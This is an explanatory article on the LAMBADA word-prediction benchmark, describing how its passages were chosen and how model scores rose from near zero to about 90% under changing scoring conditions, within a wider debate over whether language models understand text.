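# Do neural networks understand language as well as people do? LAMBADA and the dispute over what word-prediction tests show

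## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

Language models are computer systems that predict text. The large ones now in use are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. They answer questions, translate and write software well enough that many users say the models understand what they read. Computer scientists, linguists, psychologists and philosophers still dispute whether those users are right, and whether any such understanding matches a person's.

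In *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues published 10,022 short passages from stories, each missing its last word. People can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. The researchers wanted to encourage models "capable of genuine understanding of broad context in natural language text". They warned that fluent output can create an illusion of understanding. Their example was a conversational system that gave sensible but inconsistent answers about its job, saying it was a lawyer and then, when the same person reworded the question, a doctor. No language model they tried got more than 1% of the LAMBADA passages right.

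Models now get almost 90% of LAMBADA right. If the test required what it was meant to require, that score should have settled most of the dispute, but it hasn't. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different questions.

### From probabilities to a guess

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, while a word like "wasn't" gets a probability close to zero.

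Programs commonly choose a word from such a list in one of two ways. To generate text, a program can pick a word at random, giving each word a chance equal to its probability, so that "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred. It then adds the word to the text and runs the model again for the next one. To score a model on a test with one right answer, the natural choice is to count the most probable word as the model's guess.

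Language models read and predict text in units called tokens, each a whole word or part of one. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a review of what these systems can do and how they work, gives an example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". To supply this word, a model has to predict all three tokens in order, and the probability of the word is the product of their probabilities. If "un" had a probability of 0.2, "h" after it 0.5, and "appiness" after both 0.9, the word would have a probability of 0.09.

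Training is mostly the same exercise at enormous scale. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to make the true token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers then train most models further on instructions paired with good responses, human ratings of answers, and problems that reward working through intermediate steps. So "it only predicts the next word" describes how today's models produce output, but it leaves out this further training, which also shaped their predictions.

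Because a model continues whatever text it gets, a tester can set it a task by writing the task down. A zero-shot test includes no solved examples in the model's input, while a few-shot test puts a few before the question. Neither test changes the model's parameters, but the examples can raise its score considerably, sometimes simply because they show what form the answer should take. Zero-shot and few-shot scores are therefore not directly comparable.

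### Accuracy and perplexity

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's first guess is exactly the right word. It is easy to understand but rather crude, because a model gets no credit for ranking the right word second or for guessing a reasonable synonym.

Perplexity uses the probabilities themselves. It measures how surprised a model is by the true text, in the sense of how little probability the model gave it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, define it for a text W of N words as the inverse of the probability the model gives the whole text, with the Nth root taken to put long and short texts on the same scale:

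perplexity(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. For example, "So long and thanks for" can continue with "all the fish". The textbook's example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" 0.77. If it gives "fish" 0.9, the product for the three words is 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.9 ≈ 0.305. The inverse of that is about 3.28, and the cube root of the inverse, which is the perplexity, is about 1.49. If a model that had not been trained on the phrase gave the same probabilities for the first two words but only 0.01 for "fish", the product would fall to about 0.0034, the inverse would rise to about 295, and the perplexity would be about 6.7.

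A model with a perplexity of 6.7 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely words at every step. A lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. A program that picks at random from a vocabulary of 60,000 words has a perplexity of 60,000, which is the figure Paperno and colleagues list for random guessing on LAMBADA. Perplexities are only comparable when the models share a vocabulary, and a model trained on the test text will get an artificially low figure.

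Accuracy and perplexity usually improve together, but not always. Paperno and colleagues also tested their models on ordinary passages from the same novels, which they had not filtered for difficulty. On these passages, a simple model based on counts of short word sequences guessed 19.1% of the last words correctly, with a perplexity of 285. A small neural network guessed only 15.4% but had a slightly better perplexity, 277. The researchers chose accuracy as the main measure for LAMBADA, reasoning that people can name the missing word exactly, so a good model should do the same rather than just give the word a respectable probability.

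### Word guessing as a test of texts, people and machines

Researchers tested how well people could guess missing text long before neural networks could do it well. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter, and gave the right answer after each guess. In one passage of 129 letters, the subject got 89 right, or 69%. The errors fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. In a variant, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right. Out of 102 letters, 79 took a single guess and only eight took more than five.

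Shannon also varied how much text the guesser could see. The first guess was right 51% of the time with four preceding letters and 80% of the time with a hundred. From these guesses, he calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter when the guesser can see a hundred preceding letters. Perplexity is 2 raised to the number of bits, so this is equivalent to choosing among roughly 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely letters. Shannon also stated that the best guess is the letter with the highest probability given what came before, a rule that model testers still follow.

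He wanted to measure English, and he used human guessers because any speaker has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". The journalism researcher Wilson Taylor took a similar approach two years later. His "cloze procedure" of 1953 removed words from a passage, at random or at regular intervals, and had readers restore them; the more they restored, the more readable the text. *Getting Closure on Cloze* (McKamey, 2006) recounts that Taylor took the name from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to complete a familiar but unfinished pattern. His example was "Chickens cackle and _____ quack", where almost anyone supplies "ducks". Any test in which the reader supplies a word removed from a text is now called a cloze test, and LAMBADA is one.

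Taylor then used the same blanks that had measured a text's readability to measure its readers. He argued in 1956 that if a readable passage is one that people can understand, "the scores that measure readability should measure comprehension too". The abstract of his *Recent Developments in the Use of “Cloze Procedure”* (1956) lists comprehension, intelligence and knowledge among the individual differences that the procedure picks up.

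Researchers have argued ever since about how well they do so. The studies that McKamey reviews found correlations of 0.54 to 0.95 between cloze scores and other reading tests among native speakers. But among second-language learners, cloze scores also correlate with dictation, listening, grammar and vocabulary, so it is hard to tell which ability the test measures. Researchers tried to address the question more directly by shuffling the sentences of a passage before people filled in the blanks. If readers draw on the wider text, shuffling should lower their scores. Chihara and colleagues found in 1977 that it did, but Kibby in 1980 and Shanahan and colleagues in 1982 found no significant difference.

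One likely reason for such conflicts is the choice of words to remove. Deleting every sixth or seventh word removes many words like "of" and "the", which a reader can restore from the sentence alone. When Sasaki had learners think aloud during a test of that type, most items needed only information from within the clause. Yamashita deliberately removed words that depended on other sentences, and readers of that test reported using the wider text most often. LAMBADA takes the same approach more strictly, keeping only words that people failed to guess from the last sentence.

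Machine prediction developed largely apart from all this. In 1913 the mathematician Andrei Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and computed how likely a vowel was after the preceding one or two letters. Shannon applied the idea to English words in 1948. Starting in 1956, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that models of this kind could not fully account for what people know of grammar, and Jurafsky and Martin report that many linguists ignored statistical models for decades as a result. Speech engineers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University brought the models back in the 1970s, because a system makes fewer transcription errors when it can estimate which word sequences are probable. The IBM group was the first to use the terms "language model" and "perplexity" for this technology. Their models counted short sequences of words, so they learned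 nothing about one phrase from a similar phrase in different words. Neural models removed that limit by representing words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts.

So for decades engineers measured how well machines predict words without assuming that this measured comprehension well. Paperno and colleagues joined the two traditions, writing that word prediction "has the potential to probe almost any aspect of text understanding". It is also easy to run and to check against people. Taylor took the same step in 1956 with human readers, but there is less evidence to support using word prediction to measure comprehension in machines. The evidence that cloze scores track comprehension comes from correlations among people, in whom vocabulary, grammar, memory and knowledge of the world develop together. Researchers have to find out separately whether these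 abilities go together in a neural network.

### Three questions under one heading

"Do language models understand language as well as people do?" can mean at least three things.

The narrowest reading of the question is whether a model gets as many items right as people do on the same test. This is the only reading that a benchmark (a standard set of test items with fixed answers) addresses directly.

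The question can be about ability, meaning whether the model can do whatever a person who understands a text can do with it, such as answer a new question about it, notice a contradiction, or adjust when a detail changes. A good score is evidence of this ability but is not the same thing. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 case in which the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on a classic puzzle. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 passed, but it often failed when Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. Although Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors went away once the text said that a transparent bag lets people see inside, the score on the original puzzle had not revealed the weakness.

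The question can also be about understanding in the sense a philosopher would accept, which has no agreed definition. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) propose that understanding consists of causal knowledge about concepts, and they take concepts to be internal models of the world and of oneself. Chen and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Keller and Eisenmann, distinguish accounts on which a machine understands if it behaves well enough from accounts on which it also needs the right internal representations. The same machine can understand on the first kind of account but not on the second. More test results would not remove that difference, although studies of a model's internal workings might bear on it.

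A person can also understand a LAMBADA passage and still be marked wrong for filling the blank with a good synonym instead of the original word.

### The four positions, and the models they are about

Four positions on the matter have serious defenders:

- Predicting words well enough requires understanding, because beyond some point there is no other way to keep getting the next word right.
- Training on text alone cannot produce understanding, because text contains words but not the things, perceptions and purposes that the words are about.
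- Models understand in some ways and not in others, so a single yes or no misdescribes them.
- Benchmarks like LAMBADA cannot decide the matter at any score, because a right answer does not show how the system reached it.

These views can overlap. Someone who distrusts benchmarks can hold any of the other three for reasons other than benchmark results, and two people who agree on every measurable ability may still disagree about whether philosophers should call those abilities understanding.

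It also matters which models a claim is about. Much of the best-known evidence of failure comes from systems of 2023 or earlier, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Language models had already come close to 100% on several general tests of language understanding, and then on the harder tests that researchers built to replace them. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In August 2026 Jurafsky and Martin wrote that these models had "completely revolutionized" coding and that their translations sometimes matched or beat those of professionals. They also wrote that the models could take in hundreds of thousands of words of context at once, compared with about 75 in a LAMBADA passage. Ullman's transparent bag is therefore evidence about GPT-3.5 and about how a good score can mislead, but it is poor evidence about what a current model can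 do.

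## How LAMBADA was built and what its passages require

Few passages in ordinary fiction end in a word that people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone, so Paperno and colleagues discarded nearly all of the several hundred million words of novels they started with. Their selection method explains much of what the test requires and why the first models scored so badly.

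### The novels

LAMBADA's text comes from the Book Corpus, a collection of 11,038 free books from the web. *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015), by Zhu, Kiros and colleagues, introduced the collection and described the writers as "yet unpublished". Paperno and colleagues removed duplicates and potentially offensive material, which left 5,325 novels and 465 million words. They preferred unpublished novels to news, Wikipedia or famous books because general knowledge and reference works would be less help with them.

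Calling the books "unpublished" is a bit misleading. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, explain that they came from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own ebooks. Anyone could download them, including people collecting training data for later models. Bandy and Vincent also found only 7,185 distinct books among the 11,038. Romance made up 26% of the collection and fantasy 14%, and the vampire category had 600 books. The mix in LAMBADA may differ somewhat, since Paperno and colleagues removed the duplicates, but the passages are popular fiction and don't represent written English in general.

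The researchers split the novels at random into two halves. One half, 2,662 novels with 203 million words, is for training models. All the passages come from the other half: 4,869 development passages from 1,331 novels, for adjusting models, and 5,153 test passages from the remaining 1,332. Because no novel appears in more than one of these groups, a model trained only on the training novels can't have learned who the characters in a test passage are from another chapter of the same book. The split doesn't ensure this for a model trained on text from the web at large.

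### How the passages were chosen

To make each passage, the researchers took a target sentence from a novel and added the complete sentences before it until these came to at least 50 tokens (here words and punctuation marks), a minimum they chose after a pilot study. In the finished passages, this context averages 4.6 sentences. The missing word is always the last word of the target sentence. The research question didn't require this, but it makes the task more natural for people.

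The researchers first filtered the passages automatically, using four simple language models: one based on counts of four-word sequences and three small neural networks. They discarded a passage if any of the four gave the target word a probability of at least 0.00175, or about one chance in 570. A passage could therefore be discarded even if no model came close to predicting the word. This saved money, because a word that a simple model gives even a slight chance can probably be guessed from the last sentence, without paying people to confirm it.

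The remaining passages were still far too many, so the researchers took a random sample and sent it to paid workers on CrowdFlower, an online platform for small tasks. Each passage went through up to three steps:

1. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word. A wrong guess removed the passage.
2. A second person did the same.
3. Up to ten more people saw only the last sentence, with three guesses each. A single right guess removed the passage.

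The researchers made sure that nobody saw the same item both as a full passage and as a last sentence alone. The first step removed 84–86% of the original passages, the second another 6–7%, and the third another 3–5%, leaving about one in 25.

Out of 100 passages, about 15 got past the first reader, eight or nine got past the second, and four were left at the end. The second reader missed more than two in five of the words that the first reader had guessed correctly. The second step exists because, in the pilot study, the first step alone had let through passages that took "an especially able or lucky" reader. People usually couldn't guess the last word of the candidate passages, and LAMBADA consists only of those where they could, which complicates any comparison between models and people.

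The workers earned 22 cents for a page of ten passages in the first two steps and 15 cents for a page of twenty sentences in the third. More than 200,000 passages went through the first step. The 10,022 passages in the finished dataset cost an average of $1.24 each, or about $12,400 in total. Putting the last-sentence step earlier would have cost more. The researchers thought that having more readers at the first step could have improved the filtering, but they couldn't afford it.

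The researchers also accepted only the exact word, so they rejected a passage even if the reader supplied a good synonym. They considered accepting synonyms, but several people would have had to judge which alternatives fit each passage, which was not feasible for 200,000 passages.

### Two passages worked through

In one example from Paperno and colleagues' paper, a man and a woman discuss her pregnancy. She says she thought she was going to lose the baby, and he says he was scared too. She sounds surprised, he asks why, and she replies that the baby "wasn't exactly planned for". In the target sentence, he asks if she honestly thinks that he "would want you to have a _____", where the missing word is "miscarriage".

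On its own, the last sentence could end in "dog", "drink" or many other nouns. The article "a" means the missing word must be a singular noun that begins with a consonant sound, which, as Paperno and colleagues point out, rules out the otherwise plausible "abortion". The reader has to work out the rest from the conversation, keeping track of who is speaking although only one of the six turns is labelled. The reader must also see that when the woman mentions that the baby wasn't planned, she is hinting that he might have been relieved to lose it. He rejects the hint with a rhetorical question, so the blank must be something he would not have wanted, and the only candidate in the conversation is the loss of the baby. The reader then has to turn "lose the baby" into a single noun.

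Copying a likely word from the context would fail here. "Baby" appears twice, fits the grammar and often follows "have a", but it would make the man deny wanting a child just after he said he was afraid of losing it.

The second passage has no dialogue. The narrator is eating toast and fruit for breakfast under a tree after leaving a stifling kitchen, and says even the water is tasty because it is so clean and cold. The target sentence is "It almost made up for the lack of _____", and the missing word is "coffee".

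The passage never mentions coffee. The reader has to take "it" as the water, or perhaps the whole pleasant scene, and work out that the narrator is missing something people normally have with breakfast. Since the praise has just turned to the water, a drink is the natural guess, and the reader has to use what they know about breakfasts to choose which one. "Tea" would make almost as much sense, so someone from a tea-drinking family could understand every word and still get it wrong. The passage is in LAMBADA because two readers in a row thought of the same drink as the novelist.

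This example also shows that using obscure novels doesn't remove the need for general knowledge. Nobody can look up what this narrator likes to drink, but the answer still depends on knowing what people have in the morning.

### What kinds of words are left

"Coffee" and "miscarriage" are unusual, because in more than 80% of LAMBADA passages the target word, or another form of it, already occurs in the context. In a random sample of 5,000 of the passages that went to the first readers, Paperno and colleagues found that the figure was below 15%. The human steps therefore strongly favoured words that the reader had just seen, since two strangers will seldom both guess a novelist's exact word unless it has already appeared in the text.

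Proper nouns make up 48% of the target words, common nouns 37%, and verbs only 7.7%. A manual check confirmed that all the proper nouns also occur in the context. Together, the published figures imply that the target is a name from the context in about 48% of passages, another word from the context in 36%, and a word that doesn't appear there in 16%.

Names are so common partly because they pass the last step easily. In another printed example, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery are discussing a craftsman, and the target sentence is "And Polish, to boot," followed by "said _____". The answer is "Gabriel", which nobody is likely to guess from that sentence alone. Readers who see the whole passage have only three names to choose from, and Flannery has just spoken, so the speaker is probably Gabriel or Heather. The text gives little reason to prefer Gabriel, but two readers who picked between them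 at random would both be right a quarter of the time. So some passages probably got in by luck, and this is more likely with names than with other words.

Another reason, according to Paperno and colleagues, is that the blank takes a single word. If it refers to a person, a name will fit but a phrase like "the old man" won't. Pronouns would fit too, but they make up only 0.3% of the target words.

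Verbs, adjectives and adverbs are rare as answers for two reasons. People could guess the common ones, such as "ask", "now" or "quickly", from the last sentence alone, so the third step removed them. They could seldom guess adverbs like "innocently" even from the whole passage, so the first step removed those. The researchers suspect that, at least in this kind of task, people find it harder to follow a sequence of events than to follow who or what a text is referring to, but they leave this for further research. In about a third of the cases they examined where the answer was a verb or adjective that didn't occur in the context, the passage contained a closely related word, such as "death" when the answer was "died".

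Quoted speech appears in 71% of the passages, compared with 61% of the sample given to the first readers. The researchers don't know why dialogue should make the last word easier to guess.

These figures show that LAMBADA is narrower than its stated aim of testing the understanding of "broad context". Much of it tests whether a reader can keep track of people and things over five or six sentences and pick the right one. Paperno and colleagues reply that a word's presence in the context makes the reasoning easier but doesn't remove the need for it. Their examples partly support this. In one, a character begs not to be put in chains, and the other character "put down the _____". "Chains" is in the context, but the reader has to understand that the plea worked. The Gabriel passage requires much less reasoning.

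### Two earlier tests, and why word prediction

Researchers already had two large tests that involved predicting a word removed from a text. Both were cheaper to build than LAMBADA because a program made the questions and nobody checked them individually.

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made about 1.4 million questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles, which both websites summarise in a few bullet points. A program removed one name or other specific term from a bullet point, and the model had to find it in the article. The program also replaced all such terms with arbitrary markers like "ent212", so that models couldn't rely on what they knew from other articles. Otherwise, a model trained on the Daily Mail could complete a headline about fish oils and prostate X because the newspaper often writes about curing cancer. Hermann and colleagues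 wrote that performance on these questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

That was too optimistic. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) went through 100 of the CNN questions by hand. In 54 of them, a single sentence of the article matched or paraphrased the question. Another 19 could be answered from partial clues such as shared words, and only two required several sentences. The other 25 were ambiguous, too hard for people, or spoiled by errors in the automatic replacement of names. Chen and colleagues' own neural network got 73.6% on the CNN questions, which they thought was close to the most that any system could get. Later in 2016, *NewsQA*, which introduced a rival test, reported that the strongest models nearly matched people.

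The other test, the Children's Book Test, was introduced in *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). Each question takes 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book and removes a word from the last one, and the model chooses the missing word from ten candidates. There are separate questions for names, common nouns, verbs and prepositions. Hill and colleagues had 15 native English speakers answer a tenth of the test questions, some with only the last sentence and some with all 21. They also tested several neural networks, including LSTMs, which read one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, and memory networks, which store pieces of the earlier text and learn which ones to look up.

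| Missing word | People, last sentence only | People, all 21 sentences | LSTM, all 21 sentences | Memory network, all 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 52.0% | 81.6% | 41.8% | 66.6% |
| Common noun | 64.4% | 81.6% | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| Verb | 71.6% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 69.0% |
| Preposition | 67.6% | 70.8% | 79.1% | 70.3% |

The wider context raised people's scores by 30 points on names but only three on prepositions. The LSTM's score on names rose by one point, which suggests that it hardly used the other 20 sentences. It still scored higher than people on prepositions, probably because several prepositions often fit and the LSTM was better at picking the one most common in such books.

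The context matters for some of these questions and not for others, and a total score mixes the two. This was the main objection of Paperno and colleagues, who noted that people could often guess the word from the last sentence alone, and that in about a fifth of cases they couldn't guess it even with the full context. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, later found the same problem with models. They retrained models on the test after replacing the 20 context sentences with gibberish that contained the ten candidates. One model still got 50.6% of the names right, compared with 74.9% with the real context and 10% by chance. On the CNN questions, the same model fell from 77.8% to 25.6%, so those questions do require the article, though a single sentence of it is usually enough.

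Kaushik and Lipton also reported that another model did about as well on names with only the last of the 20 context sentences as with all of them. This is weaker evidence, because the model got only about 23% right either way and may have been unable to use the longer context.

The third step in building LAMBADA applied a check of this kind to every passage in advance, using people instead of models. LAMBADA also has no list of candidate answers. The dataset's readme, copied on the code-sharing site DagsHub, specifies a vocabulary of 112,745 words from which the answer must come, so a blind guess is very unlikely to succeed. The target sentence continues the story instead of summarising it, and Paperno and colleagues thought this required a different ability, that of knowing how a story or conversation might plausibly go on.

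Building LAMBADA this way kept it small. The Children's Book Test comes with 669,343 training questions in the same format as the test, while LAMBADA has only its 4,869 development passages and the raw text of the training novels. At $1.24 a passage, a large training set was unaffordable, but the researchers didn't want one anyway. They wanted to test general-purpose models rather than systems built just to finish this sort of passage, because their human readers had also managed with general reading ability and no special practice.

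The same preference explains why they chose word prediction. A test of whether one sentence follows from another needs a more complicated setup, but any language model can take LAMBADA as it is. Raw text is also practically unlimited as training material. And people can do the task without instruction in linguistics, which made it possible for paid workers to check the passages. Most of these advantages are practical and would hold even if word prediction turned out to be a poor measure of understanding. The "miscarriage" passage supports their stronger claim, that word prediction can probe almost any aspect of understanding, but one passage can't show how broad an understanding LAMBADA as a whole requires.

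### The first results

Paperno and colleagues trained several models on the 203 million words of training novels, including an LSTM and a memory network similar to one that had done well on the Children's Book Test. For comparison, they also tried some crude guessing rules. They tested all of these on both LAMBADA and the control set, which has roughly 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels. The median rank in the table is the typical position of the right word when a model's guesses are listed from most to least probable.

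| Method | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA median rank | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word from the passage | 1.6% | – | 0% |
| Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3% | – | 0% |
| Word-sequence counts | 0.1% | 993 | 19.1% |
| Word-sequence counts with cache | 0.1% | 87 | 19.1% |
| Simple recurrent neural network | 0% | 7,831 | 15.4% |
| LSTM | 0% | 324 | 21.9% |
| Memory network | 0% | 846 | 8.5% |

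The control scores show that these were reasonable models for their time. The LSTM correctly predicted more than a fifth of the last words in ordinary passages but none in LAMBADA. Picking a capitalised word at random from the passage scored 7.3%, higher than any model. If nearly all of those correct guesses were names, the method was right on about 15% of the passages that end in a name. Paperno and colleagues took this as a sign that the abundance of names isn't enough to get a good score. That is fair for random picking, but a better rule for choosing among the names could score much higher.

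The cache makes a word more probable if it has occurred recently in the text, regardless of what the passage means. Adding it to the counting model improved the correct word's median rank from 993 to 87 and cut the model's perplexity on LAMBADA from 3,125 to 768, the lowest of any model. Favoring recent words moved the correct one up the list because most of the answers are in the context, but the model still almost never ranked it first.

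The researchers also checked for a cruder bias, in which a passage's general topic gives away its last word. They trained a small network on about nine million passages in the same format as LAMBADA's to predict the last word from the passage's other words, ignoring their order. The network should have got some right if this bias existed, but it got none.

However, there is a simpler explanation for all these zeros. Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that standard language models are "bound to fail" on LAMBADA "by design". The first filter had removed every passage where any of four simple models gave the answer even a small probability. The models in the table were different, but several were of the same types, had learned from similar novels, and tended to give high or low probabilities to the same words. They were therefore almost certain to fail on the remaining passages, regardless of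 how much they understood.

The control set can't fully resolve this. It shows that the models were competent, but its passages had gone through neither the automatic filter nor the human steps. The drop from 21.9% to zero therefore reflects both the passages' need for wider context and the researchers' selection of passages on which similar models did badly. That selection also makes later progress harder to interpret, because some of the rise from zero may come from models becoming less like the four in the filter.

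Paperno and colleagues replied that future research should find a way around this difficulty, because people could still solve the passages and so should any model with good language understanding. This reply defends the test's purpose well, since the filter removed the easy passages but left the clues in the remaining ones untouched, and two readers had shown that each could be solved. It defends the 2016 scores less well, because a zero that results largely from how the passages were selected is weak evidence of how far those models were from understanding a story.

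The researchers called their experiments very preliminary. They thought the scores might rise with better tuning or with attention, a mechanism that lets a model draw directly on the relevant earlier words. But they would have been surprised if minor changes had led to human-level performance. They suspected that a successful model would need a longer-term memory and some ability to reason about what it had stored. They initially withheld the test passages for a planned public competition, then released them in September 2016 as a plain text file with the answer at the end of each line.

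## How LAMBADA scores rose, and how scoring choices affected them

In 2016, the best score on LAMBADA was 7.3%, from picking a capitalised word at random from the passage. Six years later, Google's language model PaLM got 89.7%. Most of the rise came from models getting much better at predicting text. But researchers also changed how they presented the passages and which words a model was allowed to guess, and some of these changes raised scores by about ten points each.

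| Year | System | Accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Random guessing | 7.3% | Capitalised words from the passage only |
| 2017 | Neural network reader | 49.0% | Words from the passage only |
| 2018 | Reader with help in tracking characters | 59.23% | Words from the passage only |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 52.66% | Zero-shot, any word |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 63.24% | Zero-shot, very common words excluded |
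| 2020 | GPT-3 | 86.4% | Few-shot, fill-in-the-blank format |
| 2022 | PaLM | 89.7% | Few-shot |

### Choosing among the words of the passage

The first big jump in scores came from limiting the possible answers to words in the passage, which include the right answer about 83% of the time. In *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to choose among these words. Their best network got 49.0% of the test passages right, even though it could not answer the roughly 17% that didn't contain the right word.

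The restriction helped even simple models. When Chu and colleagues applied it to older kinds of model and also excluded very common words, a model based on counts of four-word sequences got 10.7% and an LSTM got 9.2%. Similar models had scored 0.1% and 0% in 2016. The restriction may not explain the whole difference, because Chu and colleagues had also trained their models on passages whose last word also appeared earlier in the passage.

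Restricting answers to words in the passage lowers accuracy outside LAMBADA. Only 14.1% of the answers in the control set appear in the passage, and the best network with this restriction got just 9.3% of that set right, compared with 21.9% for the 2016 LSTM. Chu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not solved the general problem of predicting words.

In *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension*, Hoang, Wiseman and Rush (2018) kept the restriction and worked on one weakness, keeping track of characters. Their basic network weights each position in the passage by how well it fits the blank, adds up the weights for each word, and answers with the word that has the highest total. If "Julie" occurs twice, with weights of 0.2 and 0.25, the network chooses it over "Amy", which occurs once with a weight of 0.4. This network answered 55.6% of the test passages correctly.

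Hoang and colleagues then gave the network information about each word, such as its part of speech, whether it was among the last three words naming a person, and who was probably speaking, which they inferred with simple rules. In one of their examples, Amy and Julie are talking, and a system given the information that Amy is speaking the last line can rule her out as the answer. They also trained the network on a second task, predicting names when they came up again. With both additions, it scored 59.23%.

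As expected, the gains were largest when the answer was a name. On the development passages, accuracy rose from 75% to 82% for names, and from 75% to 83% for names of people speaking. The overall score was only about 60%, so if names make up 48% of the answers, as in LAMBADA as a whole, the network must have got only about 40% of the other passages right. Hoang and colleagues concluded that simple models might need built-in information about characters, or possibly better representations learned beforehand from other text. Within a year, learning from other text beforehand had overtaken building in information about characters.

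### GPT-2 and words that cannot end a sentence

Models that could answer with any word were still far behind. *Universal Transformers* (2018) treated LAMBADA both as language modelling and as reading comprehension. Radford, Wu and colleagues cited its score of 19% as the previous best for a language model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of web text. It scored 52.66% without any training for LAMBADA.

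Radford and colleagues found that most of the wrong guesses were reasonable continuations of the sentence but could not end it. In one LAMBADA passage, a band strikes up a jig, people dance around a courtyard, and the narrator's feet start tapping. The target sentence is "Aside from writing, I've always loved _____", and the answer is "dancing". A model that correctly predicted that the sentence was about dancing could still guess "to", because "I've always loved to dance" is good English, and it would get no credit.

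The people who checked the passages knew they were guessing the last word, but nothing in a language model's input indicates this. Radford and colleagues approximated this information with a stop-word filter, which prevents the model from predicting very common words like "to" and "the". The filter raised GPT-2's accuracy to 63.24%, a gain of more than ten percentage points, or about 545 of the 5,153 test passages.

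*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's public announcement of GPT-2, listed an accuracy of 63.24% against a previous record of 59.23%. GPT-2 would not have beaten that record without the filter. That doesn't make the claim unfair, since the earlier system was restricted even more strongly, to words in the passage. Radford and colleagues found that this restriction would have lowered GPT-2's accuracy. By their count, 19% of the answers don't appear in the passage, and GPT-2 evidently got enough of those right to outweigh the restriction's benefit.

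### GPT-3 and the fill-in-the-blank format

By early 2020, progress seemed to be slowing. Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG scored 68.0%, only about 1.5 points more than a model half its size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) quote other researchers who took this as a sign that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues disagreed, reporting that their 175-billion-parameter model, GPT-3, scored 76.2% zero-shot.

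They also found a better way to indicate that the model should supply a single final word. They rewrote each passage with a blank at the end, followed by a full stop, an arrow and the missing word. In one example, Alice goes to visit her friend, and the word after the arrow is "Bob". They gave the model several complete examples and then a passage with nothing after the arrow. The full stop shows that the sentence ends at the blank, and the examples show that the answer should be one word. Unlike the stop-word filter, this format doesn't rule out any answers.

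With several examples in this format, GPT-3's accuracy rose to 86.4% and its perplexity fell from 3.00 to 1.92. With only one example, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none, and the same drop occurred at every model size. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern. Only the one-shot and few-shot tests used the blank and arrow, so the drop suggests that this format lowered accuracy when the models had only one example.

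The few-shot format lowered the score of the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, by almost 20 points. The model could presumably follow stories as well as before, but it also had to work out an unfamiliar layout and apparently couldn't. A low few-shot score may therefore be due to weakness in either ability.

GPT-3's ten-point gain is harder to interpret. Part of it corrects an unfairness, since the examples in the prompt showed the model that it needed a last word, which people had always known. But the examples came from LAMBADA's own development passages, so they may also have shown the model that the answer is often a name or another word from the passage. The published scores don't separate these effects. Another complication is that some of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data. Two years later, PaLM's few-shot score was 89.7%, only 3.3 points higher than GPT-3's.

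### Words made of several tokens

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a word, but these models predict tokens. *Megatron-LM* (2019), which describes a model with 8.3 billion parameters, counts an answer as correct only if the model predicts every token of the word correctly. The model receives the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each token.

Suppose a model's vocabulary splits "miscarriage" into "mis" and "carriage". At the blank, the model gives "mis" a probability of 0.30 and "baby", a single token, 0.28. Since "mis" is the most probable token, the first check succeeds. The tester adds "mis" to the text, and the model now gives "carriage" 0.90, again the most probable token, so the answer counts as correct. If "baby" had been ahead at the first step, the answer would have been marked wrong no matter what came next.

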